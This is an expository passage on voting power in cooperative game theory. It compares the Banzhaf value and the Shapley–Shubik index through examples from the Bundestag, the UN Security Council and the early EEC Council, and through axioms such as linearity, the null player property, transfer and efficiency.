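| Party | Swings of one party | Swings of two | Swings of three | Normalised Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.385 | 0.400 |
| AfD, SPD (each) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.233 |
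| Greens, Left (each) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

All the swings of the two small parties are pairs, which have the lowest Shapley weight. The CDU/CSU has four swings that are not pairs, so its share is slightly higher on the Shapley–Shubik index than on the normalised Banzhaf index. But the Shapley–Shubik index does not always give large parties a higher share. Under the two-thirds rule for amending the constitution, the CDU/CSU has 0.304 on the normalised Banzhaf index and 0.300 on the Shapley–Shubik index, while each of the three smaller parties has 0.130 and 0.133. Two of a small party's three swings there are groups of three parties, a higher proportion than the CDU/CSU's four out of seven.

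### The UN Security Council

The gap is much larger in the United Nations Security Council, which has five permanent members and ten elected ones. A resolution needs nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member. Leaving abstentions aside, *Voting Power* and Weber (1979), in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, both write the rule as [39; 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 1, ..., 1]. The five permanent members have a combined weight of 35, so they need four elected members to reach the quota of 39. Without one of the permanent members, the other fourteen members have a combined weight of only 38. In practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, so this game somewhat misstates the actual rule.

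An elected member decides when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members are in favour. This happens in 84 of 16,384 coalitions, so the elected member's Banzhaf value is about 0.005. A permanent member decides when the other four permanent members and at least four elected members are in favour. This happens in 848 coalitions, so the permanent member's value is about 0.052, or about 10 times the elected member's.

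An elected member of the UN Security Council can swing 84 coalitions, each with eight other members. With fifteen voters, the Shapley value gives each of these coalitions a weight of 1/45,045, so the elected member's index is 84/45,045, or about 0.0019. The ten elected members together have less than 2 percent of the total. Each permanent member has an index of about 0.196, roughly 105 times that of an elected member.

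Both ratios are calculated from the same list of swings. The table shows how many swings a permanent member has at each coalition size and what proportion of all coalitions of that size they make up.

| Other members in favour | Permanent member's swings | Proportion of coalitions of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 210 | 7.0% |
| 9 | 252 | 12.6% |
| 10 | 210 | 21.0% |
| 11 | 120 | 33.0% |
| 12 | 45 | 49.5% |
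| 13 | 10 | 71.4% |
| 14 | 1 | 100% |

The Shapley–Shubik index is the average of these proportions over the fifteen sizes from 0 to 14, with zeros for sizes below 8. An elected member has swings at only one size, where they make up 2.8 percent of the coalitions. The three largest sizes contain only 56 of a permanent member's 848 swings, about 7 percent, but contribute three quarters of its index. The last row, where everybody else is in favour, adds 1/15 to the permanent member's index, about 36 times an elected member's entire index, but adds only 1/16,384 to its Banzhaf value.

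The factor of 105 therefore depends mostly on situations in which nearly the whole Council agrees and one permanent member could still block a decision, while the factor of 10 depends mostly on situations with eight to ten other members in favour. Choosing between the two factors requires a view on how often each situation arises.

### Owen's multilinear extension

Guillermo Owen found a way to obtain both values from one function. Let each voter i join a coalition with probability xi, independently of the others, and let f(x1, ..., xn) be the expected worth of the coalition that forms. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, write it out as

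f(x1, ..., xn) = Σ v(S) × (product of xj for j in S) × (product of 1 − xj for j not in S),

where the sum runs over all coalitions. This function is the multilinear extension of the game. "Extension" refers to the fact that f equals v whenever every probability is 0 or 1, and "multilinear" to the fact that f is a straight line in each xi when the other probabilities stay fixed.

Because f is linear in xi, its slope in that direction is the expected worth when i is certain to join minus the expected worth when i is certain to stay out. This difference is i's expected marginal contribution, given the other voters' probabilities. If all the others join with probability 1/2, every coalition of them is equally likely, and the slope is the Banzhaf value. *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* (Owen, 1975) describes the Banzhaf value as the derivative of f with respect to xi at the midpoint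 of the unit cube.

The Shapley value's weights come from giving all voters the same probability t of joining a coalition and letting t run from 0 to 1, along the diagonal of the cube. A particular coalition of s others then has probability t^s × (1−t)^(n−1−s), and averaging this over all t gives the Shapley weight, s!(n−s−1)!/n!. The Shapley value is the average slope along the diagonal, while the Banzhaf value is the slope at its midpoint, where t = 1/2. A diagonal formula also exists for games with infinitely many tiny players, where a player's Shapley value is the player's marginal contribution to a "perfect sample" of the population, averaged over all sample sizes. Earlier proofs covered only games smooth enough to have derivatives, and *Values and Derivatives* extends the formula to much larger classes.

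In [3; 2, 1, 1], a coalition wins if it contains the first voter and at least one other, so

f = x1 × (x2 + x3 − x2x3).

The slope in x1 is x2 + x3 − x2x3. At the midpoint, where every variable is 1/2, it equals 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, the first voter's Banzhaf value. Along the diagonal, where every variable is t, it equals 2t − t², and its average from t = 0 to t = 1 is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, the voter's Shapley–Shubik index. The slope in x2 is x1(1 − x3). At the midpoint it equals 1/4, the second voter's Banzhaf value. Along the diagonal it equals t − t², and its average is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the second voter's Shapley–Shubik index.

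The same curves explain why the two indices differ for the Security Council. At t = 1/2, a permanent member is ten times as likely to decide as an elected one. At t = 0.9, where almost everyone favours the resolution, a permanent member decides about 66 percent of the time and an elected member about 0.004 percent, a ratio of some 18,000. The Shapley–Shubik index includes this part of the diagonal, which the Banzhaf value leaves out.

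### Independent voters and voters with a common standard

In 1977 Philip Straffin turned the two averages into models of how people vote. Shenoy (1982), in *The Banzhaf Power Index for Political Games*, explains them in terms of the probability that one voter's vote changes the result. In both models, each voter has some probability of voting yes on a given proposal. Under Straffin's independence assumption, each voter's probability is drawn separately and uniformly from 0 to 1. Under his homogeneity assumption, a single such draw applies to all voters. The probability that a voter's vote changes the result equals the Banzhaf value under independence and the Shapley–Shubik index under homogeneity.

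In the homogeneous case, all voters have the same probability t, so the probabilities again lie on the cube's diagonal. In the independent case, each voter's probability is drawn separately, so the probabilities can fall anywhere in the cube. Marichal and Mathonet confirm that the average slope over the cube equals the slope at its midpoint. This is because the slope is linear in each of the other voters' probabilities, so averaging over separate draws replaces each probability with its mean, 1/2.

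One can think of homogeneity as a common standard that varies from proposal to proposal. Some proposals appeal to nearly everyone and others to almost no one, but on any given proposal each voter decides separately, with the same probability of voting yes. Any two voters agree two thirds of the time, compared with half the time under independence. In the Security Council, the chance that all fourteen other members vote yes is 1/15 under homogeneity and 1/16,384 under independence.

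*Power Indices and minimal winning Coalitions* (2008) gives a rule of thumb that the Banzhaf measure should be used when voters decide completely independently, and the Shapley–Shubik index when a common belief influences all of them. In *Power Indices And Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, Leech notes that the Shapley–Shubik index requires stronger conditions, because the voters must share one probability and its distribution must be uniform. The Banzhaf value requires only that the voters' probabilities be drawn independently with a mean of one half. This makes it less sensitive to the details of the model, but it still depends on independence, which is itself a demanding assumption.

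Many real bodies fit neither model. Parties in a parliament may share a standard with their allies and reject whatever their opponents like. Shenoy models such cases by placing voters at points in a space of ideologies, where a voter's position and the direction of a proposal determine his probability of voting yes. If all voters are at the centre, every probability is 1/2 and the model gives the Banzhaf value. If all are at the same extreme point and proposals follow a particular distribution of directions, it gives the Shapley–Shubik index. Other arrangements give neither. In [3; 2, 1, 1] with a single left–right dimension, suppose the first voter is at one extreme and the other two are at the opposite one. Each voter then decides with probability 1/2. If all three are at the same extreme, they always vote alike. The first voter still decides half the time, but the other two never do, because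 each can decide only when the first votes yes and the other votes no.

### When the two must rank voters alike

The Banzhaf and Shapley values can differ widely in size, but in any weighted voting game they rank the voters' power in the same order. This follows from the desirability relation, which *Voting Power* traces to John Isbell in 1956. Voter i is at least as desirable as voter j if replacing j by i never turns a winning coalition into a losing one.

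Suppose voter i is at least as desirable as voter j, and take any coalition S that contains neither. The marginal contribution of i to S minus that of j is v(S with i) − v(S with j), which cannot be negative. The difference is the same when i joins S with j and j joins S with i, because both end in the same coalition. In each comparison, the coalitions that i and j join have the same size, so the Banzhaf and Shapley values both give them equal weight. Summing the weighted contributions therefore makes i's value at least as high as j's on both measures. It is strictly higher on both if at least one S wins with i but loses with j, because all the weights are positive.

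In a weighted voting game, a voter with more votes is at least as desirable as one with fewer, meaning that the first can always replace the second in a winning coalition without making it lose. Any two voters are therefore comparable. Game theorists call a simple game with this property complete, and the Banzhaf and Shapley values rank voters identically in every complete game. In other simple games, the values can rank two voters differently only if neither can always replace the other.

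*Voting Power* gives an example from Straffin in which the two measures rank voters differently. A proposal must pass two committees. The first has four members with one vote each and needs two votes. The second has a chair with two votes and three ordinary members with one vote each, and it needs three votes. A member of the first committee has a Banzhaf value of 12/64, and an ordinary member of the second has 11/64. Their Shapley–Shubik indices are about 0.093 and 0.105. When support is high, the first committee almost always passes a proposal without needing any one member, while the second is more often a vote short. The Shapley–Shubik index gives these situations more weight because it averages over all levels of support, while the Banzhaf value uses only the case where each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no.

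Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, report a rare case in which the Shapley and Banzhaf values produce different rankings in the Council of the European Union. A decision there needs the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the population. The two values must rank countries voting singly in the same order, because a more populous country can always replace a less populous one without reducing the number of states in favor or the population they represent. But Kovács and colleagues also study countries that vote as blocs. Poland, Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary together count as four states but have fewer people than Germany, so neither the bloc nor Germany can always replace the other, and identical rankings are not guaranteed.

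### Fitting a game by a sum

Both values also solve a least-squares problem in statistics. Suppose we estimate the worth of a coalition as a constant c plus a fixed number bi for each member i. Few games fit such a formula exactly. In *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, Hammer and Holzman (1992) looked for the c and bi that minimize the sum of the squared errors over all 2^n coalitions. When every coalition counts equally, the best bi is voter i's Banzhaf value.

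In the full list of coalitions, each combination of the other players appears once with player i and once without, so i's presence is unrelated to anyone else's, as in a well-designed experiment. The best estimate of i's effect is therefore the average worth of the coalitions with i minus the average worth of those without, which is i's average marginal contribution.

For [3; 2, 1, 1], the best fit has c = −1/4 and the numbers 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The estimate for all three voters together is correct, since −1/4 + 3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The largest error is for the first voter alone, who loses but has an estimate of 1/2. The fit gives the Banzhaf values only if it includes the constant. Without it, the best fit would be 5/8, 1/8 and 1/8.

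The Shapley value solves a related problem with two changes, as Abraham Charnes and colleagues showed in 1988. First, the fit has no constant, and the voters' numbers must add up to v(N). Second, errors for very small and very large coalitions count more. Each coalition of size s, other than the empty coalition and N, has a weight proportional to (s−1)!(n−s−1)!. With fifteen voters, an error for a coalition of one or fourteen counts 1,716 times as much as an error for a coalition of seven or eight. With three voters, all these weights are equal, but requiring the numbers to add up to 1 is enough to change the fit for [3; 2, 1, 1] to 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

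The equal-weight fit is a good argument for the Banzhaf value as a summary of the voting rule itself, since someone who knows only the rule has no obvious reason to care more about errors for one coalition than for another. But the argument assumes equal weighting. Someone who thinks some coalitions are more likely than others would weight the errors accordingly, and Marichal and Mathonet show that this leads to a different index.

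### Influence over outcomes and shares of a prize

Requiring the numbers to add up to the worth of N makes sense if there is something to divide. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *A Priori Voting Power*, distinguish two ideas of voting power. I-power is a voter's potential influence over the outcome of decisions. P-power is the share a voter can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. They associate the Banzhaf value with I-power and the Shapley–Shubik index with P-power.

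A vote on a tax law is about influence, since the winners have nothing to divide. Cabinet posts are closer to a prize, because a coalition that forms a government has a limited number of them to distribute.

Coleman made essentially this distinction when he objected to the Shapley–Shubik index in 1971. Leech (2002) reports in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* that Coleman saw little basis for treating votes as joining orders. Using these orders makes the smallest and largest coalitions dominate the calculation, although a coalition's size seems irrelevant to whether a voter can change the result. Coleman also held that the number 1 assigned to a winning coalition only labels it as winning, and that the Shapley–Shubik index wrongly treats this number as a quantity the members can split. This is a strong objection to interpreting most legislative votes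 as the division of a prize. It is weaker against Straffin's model, which yields the same index from votes with a common standard and doesn't involve a prize.

It is also unclear whether the Shapley–Shubik index measures expected shares well when there is a prize. In their 1998 book, Felsenthal and Machover were themselves somewhat sceptical of treating power as a prize. In [3; 2, 1, 1], the index gives the second and third voters a sixth of the prize each. But if the first voter agrees to pay the second anything, the third can offer to join for less, and the two small voters can keep undercutting each other until the first gets almost everything. The nucleolus, which divides the prize to minimize the largest complaint of any coalition, gives the first voter all of it. *Voting Power* describes the nucleolus as a compelling measure when voters bargain over a surplus, and the bargaining procedures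 that lead to the Shapley–Shubik index as less natural.

However, *Voting Power* also interprets the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence. Proposals often change while their supporters negotiate. If voters join in order of enthusiasm, the pivot is the least enthusiastic supporter whose vote the proposal needs, so the others have most reason to change the details to suit him. Suppose the five Bundestag parties took random positions on a single left–right scale, with every order equally likely, and the majority chose a policy on that scale. The position of the party holding the middle seat would be the policy that no other could defeat. The CDU/CSU would be that party 40 percent of the time, which equals its Shapley–Shubik index, even though there is no prize to divide. The distinction between influence and prize therefore doesn't settle which index to use, because measures of influence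 over a fixed yes-or-no proposal and over what the proposal contains can differ.

Weber defends the Shapley–Shubik index by imagining voters at random positions along a line, with each voter joining those ahead of him. The Shapley value treats a voter's own position as random too, but the Banzhaf value corresponds to a voter who places himself exactly in the middle and everyone else at random. If all voters reason this way, their beliefs conflict, since they cannot all be in the middle. Weber concludes that adding their values together is like "adding apples and oranges". But the conflict comes from his story about positions. In the coin-flip model, one probability distribution describes all the votes, and each voter's value is a probability calculated from it. His objection is more damaging to the normalised index, which adds the values and treats the total as something to share.

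Leech compared the two indices with evidence about real influence, using share ownership in 444 large British companies in 1985 and 1986. Studies of corporate control and stock exchange rules suggest that a holding of 20 to 30 percent often gives working control when the other shares are widely dispersed, so Leech looked for an index close to 1 in such cases. At Sun Life, the largest shareholder had 22 percent of the votes and the next largest had 3.5 percent. The largest shareholder's Banzhaf index was 0.98 and its Shapley–Shubik index was 0.28. At Liberty, where two shareholders had almost 23 percent each, the largest had a Banzhaf index of 0.20 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.25. Only the Banzhaf index was much lower at Liberty, where a rival of equal size removed control. Leech judged the Shapley–Shubik index unsuitable for measuring power in these companies.

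The two models of voting account for most of the difference at Sun Life. If thousands of small shareholders vote independently and at random, their votes split almost evenly, and a block of 22 percent decides nearly every time. If they share a common standard, the block decides only when between about 36 and 64 percent of the other votes are in favour, which happens 28 percent of the time. Leech's result is therefore good evidence for the Banzhaf index where the small voters are scattered and uncoordinated. It is weaker evidence for using the index in a parliament or the Security Council, where there are few voters and they confer before voting.

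## Linearity, symmetry, anonymity and the null player property

Leech's company data support the Banzhaf index for one kind of voting body, but axioms allow a more general comparison. Let φ be any rule that gives each player i in a game v a number φ_i(v). The Banzhaf and Shapley values both satisfy the four axioms in this section, as does a large family of other values.

### Linearity

A value is linear if, for any two games v and w with the same players and any numbers a and b,

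φ_i(av + bw) = a φ_i(v) + b φ_i(w).

Linearity means that if every coalition's worth in one game is a weighted sum of its worths in two others, then every player's value in that game is the sum of their values in the other two, with the same weights. Suppose a fair coin, tossed independently of the votes, decides which of two voting rules applies. A voter's chance of deciding the result is then the average of their chances under the two rules, as linearity requires when the weights a and b are both 1/2.

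The Banzhaf value is linear. For any coalition S without player i, the player's marginal contribution to S in the game av + bw is a times the contribution in v plus b times the contribution in w. The Banzhaf value adds up these contributions with a weight of 1/2^(n−1) each in every game, so player i's value in av + bw is a times the value in v plus b times the value in w. The same proof works for the Shapley value, because its weights don't depend on the game either.

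The normalised Banzhaf index is not linear, because it divides by a total that changes from game to game. The players' indices add up to 1 in every game, so their totals from two games add up to 2, while the indices in the sum of the games still add up to 1. Pitz and Ferraz avoid this mismatch by multiplying the index by v(N), but the result is still not linear. Suppose there are three players, and a coalition wins one game if it includes the first player and wins a second game only if it includes all three. The Banzhaf values are 1, 0 and 0 in the first game and 1/4 each in the second, so the first player's rescaled indices are 1 and 1/3, which add up to 4/3. In the sum of the games, the Banzhaf values are 5/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and N is worth 2, so the first player's rescaled index is 2 × 5/7, or 10/7, rather than 4/3.

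### The null player property

The null player property requires φ_i(v) = 0 for every null player i, meaning a player for whom v(S with i) = v(S) for every coalition S. The Banzhaf value satisfies it because it averages a player's marginal contributions, which are all zero for a null player.

The best-known null player in a real institution is Luxembourg in the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958. Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each and Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, so the game was [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. Luxembourg had no swings, because the quota and the other members' votes were all even.

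*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that textbooks usually leave out part of the rule. Twelve votes were enough only when the treaty required the Council to act on a proposal from the European Commission. For other decisions by weighted voting, at least four of the six states also had to agree. Germany, France and Italy then had enough votes but needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. Luxembourg therefore had one swing among 32 coalitions, and a Banzhaf value of 1/32.

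Equal division, which gives each player v(N)/n, is linear and treats all players alike, but it fails the null player property. It would give Luxembourg 1/6 under either rule. Even a mild relaxation of the axiom admits similar values. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) cites a result of André Casajus and Frank Huettner on linear, symmetric and efficient values. If the axiom requires only that a null player not get a negative amount when v(N) is zero or more, the values that qualify are the mixtures of equal division and the Shapley value in which the weight on equal division is not negative.

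Dimitrov and Sun report that experiments by Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen on how people share money found strong support for symmetry and additivity but none for the null player property. This is a reason to doubt that the axiom describes how people divide a prize, since they may want to give something to a partner who added nothing. It is little reason to doubt the axiom as a condition on influence, since Luxembourg could not change any decision under the 12-vote rule, even if its partners were generous.

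### Symmetry and anonymity

Players i and j are symmetric in a game v if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither. The symmetry axiom requires φ_i(v) = φ_j(v) for any such pair. In the Council, Germany and France are symmetric, and so are Belgium and the Netherlands.

Anonymity concerns names. Let π be a renaming of the players, and let πv be the game in which the renamed coalition π(S) has the worth that S had in v. A value is anonymous if

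φ_π(i)(πv) = φ_i(v)

for every game, player and renaming. Symmetry compares two players within one game, while anonymity compares a player with whoever has the same role in a renamed game.

The Banzhaf value is anonymous because renaming the players by a permutation π matches each coalition without i in v to exactly one coalition without π(i) in πv, and the two players make the same marginal contribution to these matched coalitions. The value of i in v and the value of π(i) in πv are therefore averages of the same 2^(n−1) numbers.

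Symmetry follows from anonymity. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, prove this by letting π swap two symmetric players i and j. The swap doesn't change a coalition that contains both players or neither, and a coalition that contains only one of them has the same worth when the other replaces them. Therefore πv = v. Anonymity gives φ_j(πv) = φ_i(v), so φ_j(v) = φ_i(v).

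One rule that fails both symmetry and anonymity puts the players in a fixed order and gives each player their marginal contribution to the players ahead of them. If the Council's order is Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, then Italy brings the total to the required 12 votes and gets 1. Germany and France get nothing, although they have as many votes as Italy. The rule is still linear, and it gives null players zero. Abe (2026) uses a version that averages a fixed order and its reverse in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*. In the reversed order, France brings the total past 12, so after averaging, France and Italy get 1/2 each and Germany still gets nothing.

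Symmetry alone does not imply anonymity. A rule that gives every player the worth of player 1 alone is linear, and it is symmetric because everyone gets the same number, but that number depends on who is called player 1. A second rule uses the Banzhaf value in games where player 1 is a null player and the Shapley value in all others. This rule is symmetric and gives null players zero, but it also depends on the numbering. If three specific players out of four must all agree and the fourth is a null player, the three get 1/4 each when the null player is number 1 and 1/3 each otherwise.

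Neither example satisfies both linearity and the null player property. Any symmetric value that satisfies both must also be anonymous. The proof treats games as combinations of unanimity games.

### Building every game from unanimity games

The unanimity game on T, written u_T, gives a coalition worth 1 if it contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Every cooperative game v is a weighted sum of these games. The weight d_T is v(T) minus the weights of all the smaller coalitions inside T, so the weights can be computed by starting with single players and working up to larger coalitions. Game theorists call d_T the dividend of T, because it is the worth that T creates beyond what its parts create.

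In [3; 2, 1, 1], the first voter wins with either of the others, so the coalitions {1, 2} and {1, 3} each have a dividend of 1. All three voters together are also worth 1, so their dividend is 1 − 2 = −1, and the game equals u_{1,2} + u_{1,3} − u_{1,2,3}. Because every game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games, a linear value is known for every game once it is known for the unanimity games. Here the first voter's Banzhaf value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, and the Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

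Suppose that φ is linear and symmetric and gives null players zero. In the unanimity game on a coalition R, the players outside R are null players, so they get zero. The members of R are symmetric, so they all get the same number, c_R. We still have to show that c_R depends only on the size of R.

Let T be a coalition that contains neither i nor j, and let w be the sum of the unanimity games on T ∪ {i} and T ∪ {j}. If i or j alone joins a coalition S that contains neither of them, the resulting coalition is worth 1 in w when S contains T, and 0 otherwise. So i and j are symmetric in w, and φ_i(w) = φ_j(w). Player i is a null player in the game on T ∪ {j}, and j is a null player in the game on T ∪ {i}. By linearity and the null player property, φ_i(w) is then the number for T ∪ {i} and φ_j(w) is the number for T ∪ {j}, so these two numbers are equal.

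Any coalition can be turned into any other of the same size by replacing one member at a time, so c_R depends only on size. Renaming the players turns a unanimity game into one on a coalition of the same size, so each player keeps the same value under the new name. By linearity, this holds for all games, so φ is anonymous. Malawski showed that efficiency can replace the null player property in this result.

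A value that satisfies these axioms is determined by n numbers c_1, ..., c_n, where c_t is what each of the t players gets in a unanimity game on those players. For the Banzhaf value c_t is 1/2^(t−1), and for the Shapley value it is 1/t.

### The transfer axiom for simple games

The sum of two simple games is not simple, so linearity places no restriction on an index that covers only simple games. In 1975 Dubey replaced it with an axiom about two combinations that always are simple. In the game "v or w", a coalition wins if it wins in at least one of the two games. In "v and w", it must win in both. The transfer axiom requires

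φ_i(v or w) + φ_i(v and w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w).

This is the replacement condition that Felsenthal and Machover do not find compelling.

Any linear value satisfies transfer. *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games with several levels* (2020) uses the fact that the larger of two numbers plus the smaller equals their sum. A coalition's worth in "v or w" is the larger of its worths in v and w, and its worth in "v and w" is the smaller. The sum of these two cooperative games is therefore v + w, so a linear value must give each player the same total across "v or w" and "v and w" as across v and w.

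The Council's rules provide an example. Let v be the game in which a coalition needs 12 votes to win, and w the game in which it needs four states. The Council used "v and w" for decisions that did not require a Commission proposal. It never used "v or w", but the calculation requires that game too. The table shows each member's swings among the 32 coalitions of the other members.

| Member | 12 votes | Four states | Both | At least one |
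|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 6 | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| All six members | 42 | 60 | 42 | 60 |

For Luxembourg, 0 + 10 = 1 + 9, and the other rows balance in the same way. The normalised index does not satisfy transfer. Luxembourg's indices add up to 0 + 10/60, or about 0.167, under the separate rules, but to 1/42 + 9/60, or about 0.174, under the combined rules.

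Abe also gives an equivalent wording that is easier to judge. If the same coalitions go from losing to winning in two different games, each player's power must change by the same amount in both. Germany, France and Italy form the only coalition with 12 votes but fewer than four states. When the four-state condition makes this coalition lose, each member loses one swing, because it can no longer make the other two win by joining them. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg gain one swing each, because any of them can join the three as the fourth state. The changes are the same going from "at least one" to "four states", where the same coalition goes from winning to losing.

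Transfer requires equal gains for Luxembourg, which went from no swings to one, and the Netherlands, which went from 6 to 7. This is right if the index measures a chance of deciding, since each country can now decide in one more of 32 equally likely cases. It is less obviously right if the index measures a share of a prize. What a player can demand may depend on the alternatives he already has, so a first swing might count for more than a seventh. *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* offers a clearer restatement of this obscure axiom and a weaker alternative, which characterise both indices on a large class of simple games.

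Transfer can do the work of linearity because every simple game is an "or" combination of unanimity games, one for each smallest winning coalition. An "and" combination of two unanimity games is the unanimity game on all their members together. In [3; 2, 1, 1], the smallest winning coalitions are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and transfer gives

φ_i(v) = φ_i(u_{1,2}) + φ_i(u_{1,3}) − φ_i(u_{1,2,3}),

which is the formula that linearity gave. Repeating this step reduces any simple game to unanimity games. Dubey could then prove that the Shapley–Shubik index is the only index that satisfies transfer, symmetry, efficiency and the null player property. The unrescaled Banzhaf value also satisfies transfer, as *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) notes, but it is not efficient.

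Abe shows that Dubey's theorem holds with a weaker transfer axiom if the index is self-dual, meaning that it gives each player the same power in a simple game and in its dual. A coalition wins in the dual if it can block everyone else from winning in the original game. Blocking a 12-vote decision in the Council takes 6 votes, so the dual game is [6; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. For a self-dual index, transfer has to hold only for games without a veto player, meaning a player whom every winning coalition needs. If a game has a veto player, its dual has none unless the game is a dictatorship, so one can apply transfer to the duals and use self-duality to get the result for the original games.

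Abe's theorem also assumes efficiency, so it concerns the Shapley–Shubik index. But the Banzhaf value is self-dual too. If S is a swing for i, the coalition of everyone outside S except i is a swing for i in the dual game, so i has the same number of swings in both games. Coleman's two measures are not self-dual, because a voter's power to prevent action in a game is his power to initiate it in the dual. Self-duality therefore suits an index that is meant to treat passing and blocking alike.

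### Why marginal contributions are all that matter

Linearity and the null player property together force a value to be a weighted sum of marginal contributions. Pitz and Ferraz give a short proof, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean. Take two games in which player i makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition. If we subtract one game from the other, i is a null player in the difference and gets zero there. By linearity, i then has the same value in both games. A player's value therefore depends only on the list of his 2^(n−1) marginal contributions. Any list of numbers can occur in some game, and the value is linear in the list, so it has the form

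φ_i(v) = Σ p_i(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over the coalitions S without i. The weights p_i(S) are the same for every game, but they may be negative and may differ from player to player.

Weber obtained the same formula for simple games without adding games together. He assumed that a player's value is a sum of fixed amounts, one for each winning coalition and another for each losing one, which the transfer axiom implies. Working from the largest coalitions down, he then used games in which i is a null player to show that the amounts for S and for S with i must cancel.

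Anonymity makes the weights depend on size alone. Consider a game in which only one coalition, S with i, is worth 1 and all others are worth 0. The only coalition to which i contributes anything is S, so φ_i(v) equals p_i(S). Now rename the players so that i becomes j and S becomes any other coalition of the same size that does not contain j. In the renamed game φ_j equals the weight that j has for the new coalition, and anonymity requires the two weights to be equal. The formula becomes

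φ_i(v) = Σ p_s × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where s is the number of players in S. The rule with a fixed order shows what happens without anonymity: a player's whole weight falls on the one coalition of those ahead of him.

### Semivalues

Two further axioms are needed to ensure that the weights form an average. One of these, positivity, requires that no player has a negative value in a game where adding players never lowers a coalition's worth. Suppose a coalition wins if it has more than s members. Player i then contributes 1 to every coalition of s others and 0 to the rest, so his value is p_s times the number of such coalitions. Under positivity this value must be at least zero, so no weight can be negative.

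The dummy player axiom requires that if a player adds exactly his worth alone to every coalition, his value equals that worth. In a simple game, a dummy player is either a null player or a dictator, whose support is both necessary and sufficient for a proposal to pass. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* notes that writers who call Luxembourg a dummy usually mean a null player. A dictator contributes 1 to every coalition, so his value is the sum of all the coalition weights. The axiom sets this sum to 1, which only fixes the unit of measurement. Banzhaf's raw count of swings from 1965 satisfies the other axioms but gives a dictator 2^(n−1).

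A value that satisfies all these axioms is a semivalue, an average of marginal contributions in which a coalition's weight depends only on its size. Every semivalue also satisfies the axioms, since the proofs given for the Banzhaf value work for any such average. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, studied the wider class of probabilistic values. These satisfy linearity, positivity and the dummy player axiom, but not necessarily anonymity, so they may give different weights to coalitions of the same size.

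For a fixed set of players, a semivalue can use any non-negative weights that sum to 1 over the coalitions a player can join, and the weights for different numbers of players need not be related. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) gives the example of a rule that uses the Shapley value for an odd number of players and the Banzhaf value for an even number. Under this rule, if three players must all agree and a fourth is a null player, the three get 1/4 each, but they get 1/3 each if the null player leaves.

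The Null Player Out axiom requires that removing a null player leave the other players' values unchanged. Each coalition of s players in the smaller game corresponds to two coalitions in the larger game, one with the null player and one without. Its weight in the smaller game must therefore equal the sum of the weights for sizes s and s + 1 in the larger game. The Banzhaf weights satisfy this condition because the weight in a game with n players, 1/2^(n−1), is twice the weight in a game with n + 1 players, 1/2^n. The Shapley weights also satisfy it.

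Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, built this consistency into their definition by drawing the players of every game from one infinite population. They proved that the weights must then have the form

p_s = the average of t^s × (1−t)^(n−1−s),

where t follows some probability distribution between 0 and 1. The same distribution applies to games of every size. As on the diagonal of Owen's cube, the Banzhaf value comes from t = 1/2 and the Shapley value from a uniform t. If t is always 2/3, the result is another semivalue, a voter's chance of deciding when everyone else leans towards yes.

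One of their two proofs uses a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. It represents the coalition that player i joins as an infinite list of zeros and ones recording which of the other players belong to it. By anonymity, reordering the list does not change its probabilities. De Finetti's theorem then implies that the entries behave like tosses of a single coin whose bias, t, was chosen at random.

The semivalue axioms also limit what a value can detect, because every semivalue depends only on each player's total dividend from coalitions of each size. This follows from writing the game as a weighted sum of unanimity games. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) describes a game with players a, b, c and d in which the only nonzero dividends are 1 for the pairs ab and cd and −1 for ac and bd. Each player's dividends cancel, so every semivalue gives everyone zero, even though the players affect one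 another.

No such games exist with three players or fewer. Fried checked all 7,579 simple games with five players and found voting rules that differ by more than a renaming of the players but have identical values under every semivalue. None of these rules is a weighted voting game, and Fried conjectures that this holds more generally.

### Efficiency selects the Shapley value

A value is efficient if the players' values always add up to v(N). The Shapley value is the only value that satisfies efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the null player property. Gevaert and Saeys, adapting a proof from Dubey, first find the value in unanimity games. In the unanimity game on a coalition T, players outside T are null players and get nothing. By efficiency, the values of the t members of T add up to 1, so by symmetry each member gets 1/t. Linearity then determines the value in every other game.

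The normalised Banzhaf index therefore cannot be extended to a linear value on all games while staying efficient, symmetric and consistent with the null player property, because only the Shapley value has all four properties. Rescaling the Banzhaf value to make it efficient always violates linearity, or the transfer axiom if only simple games are considered.

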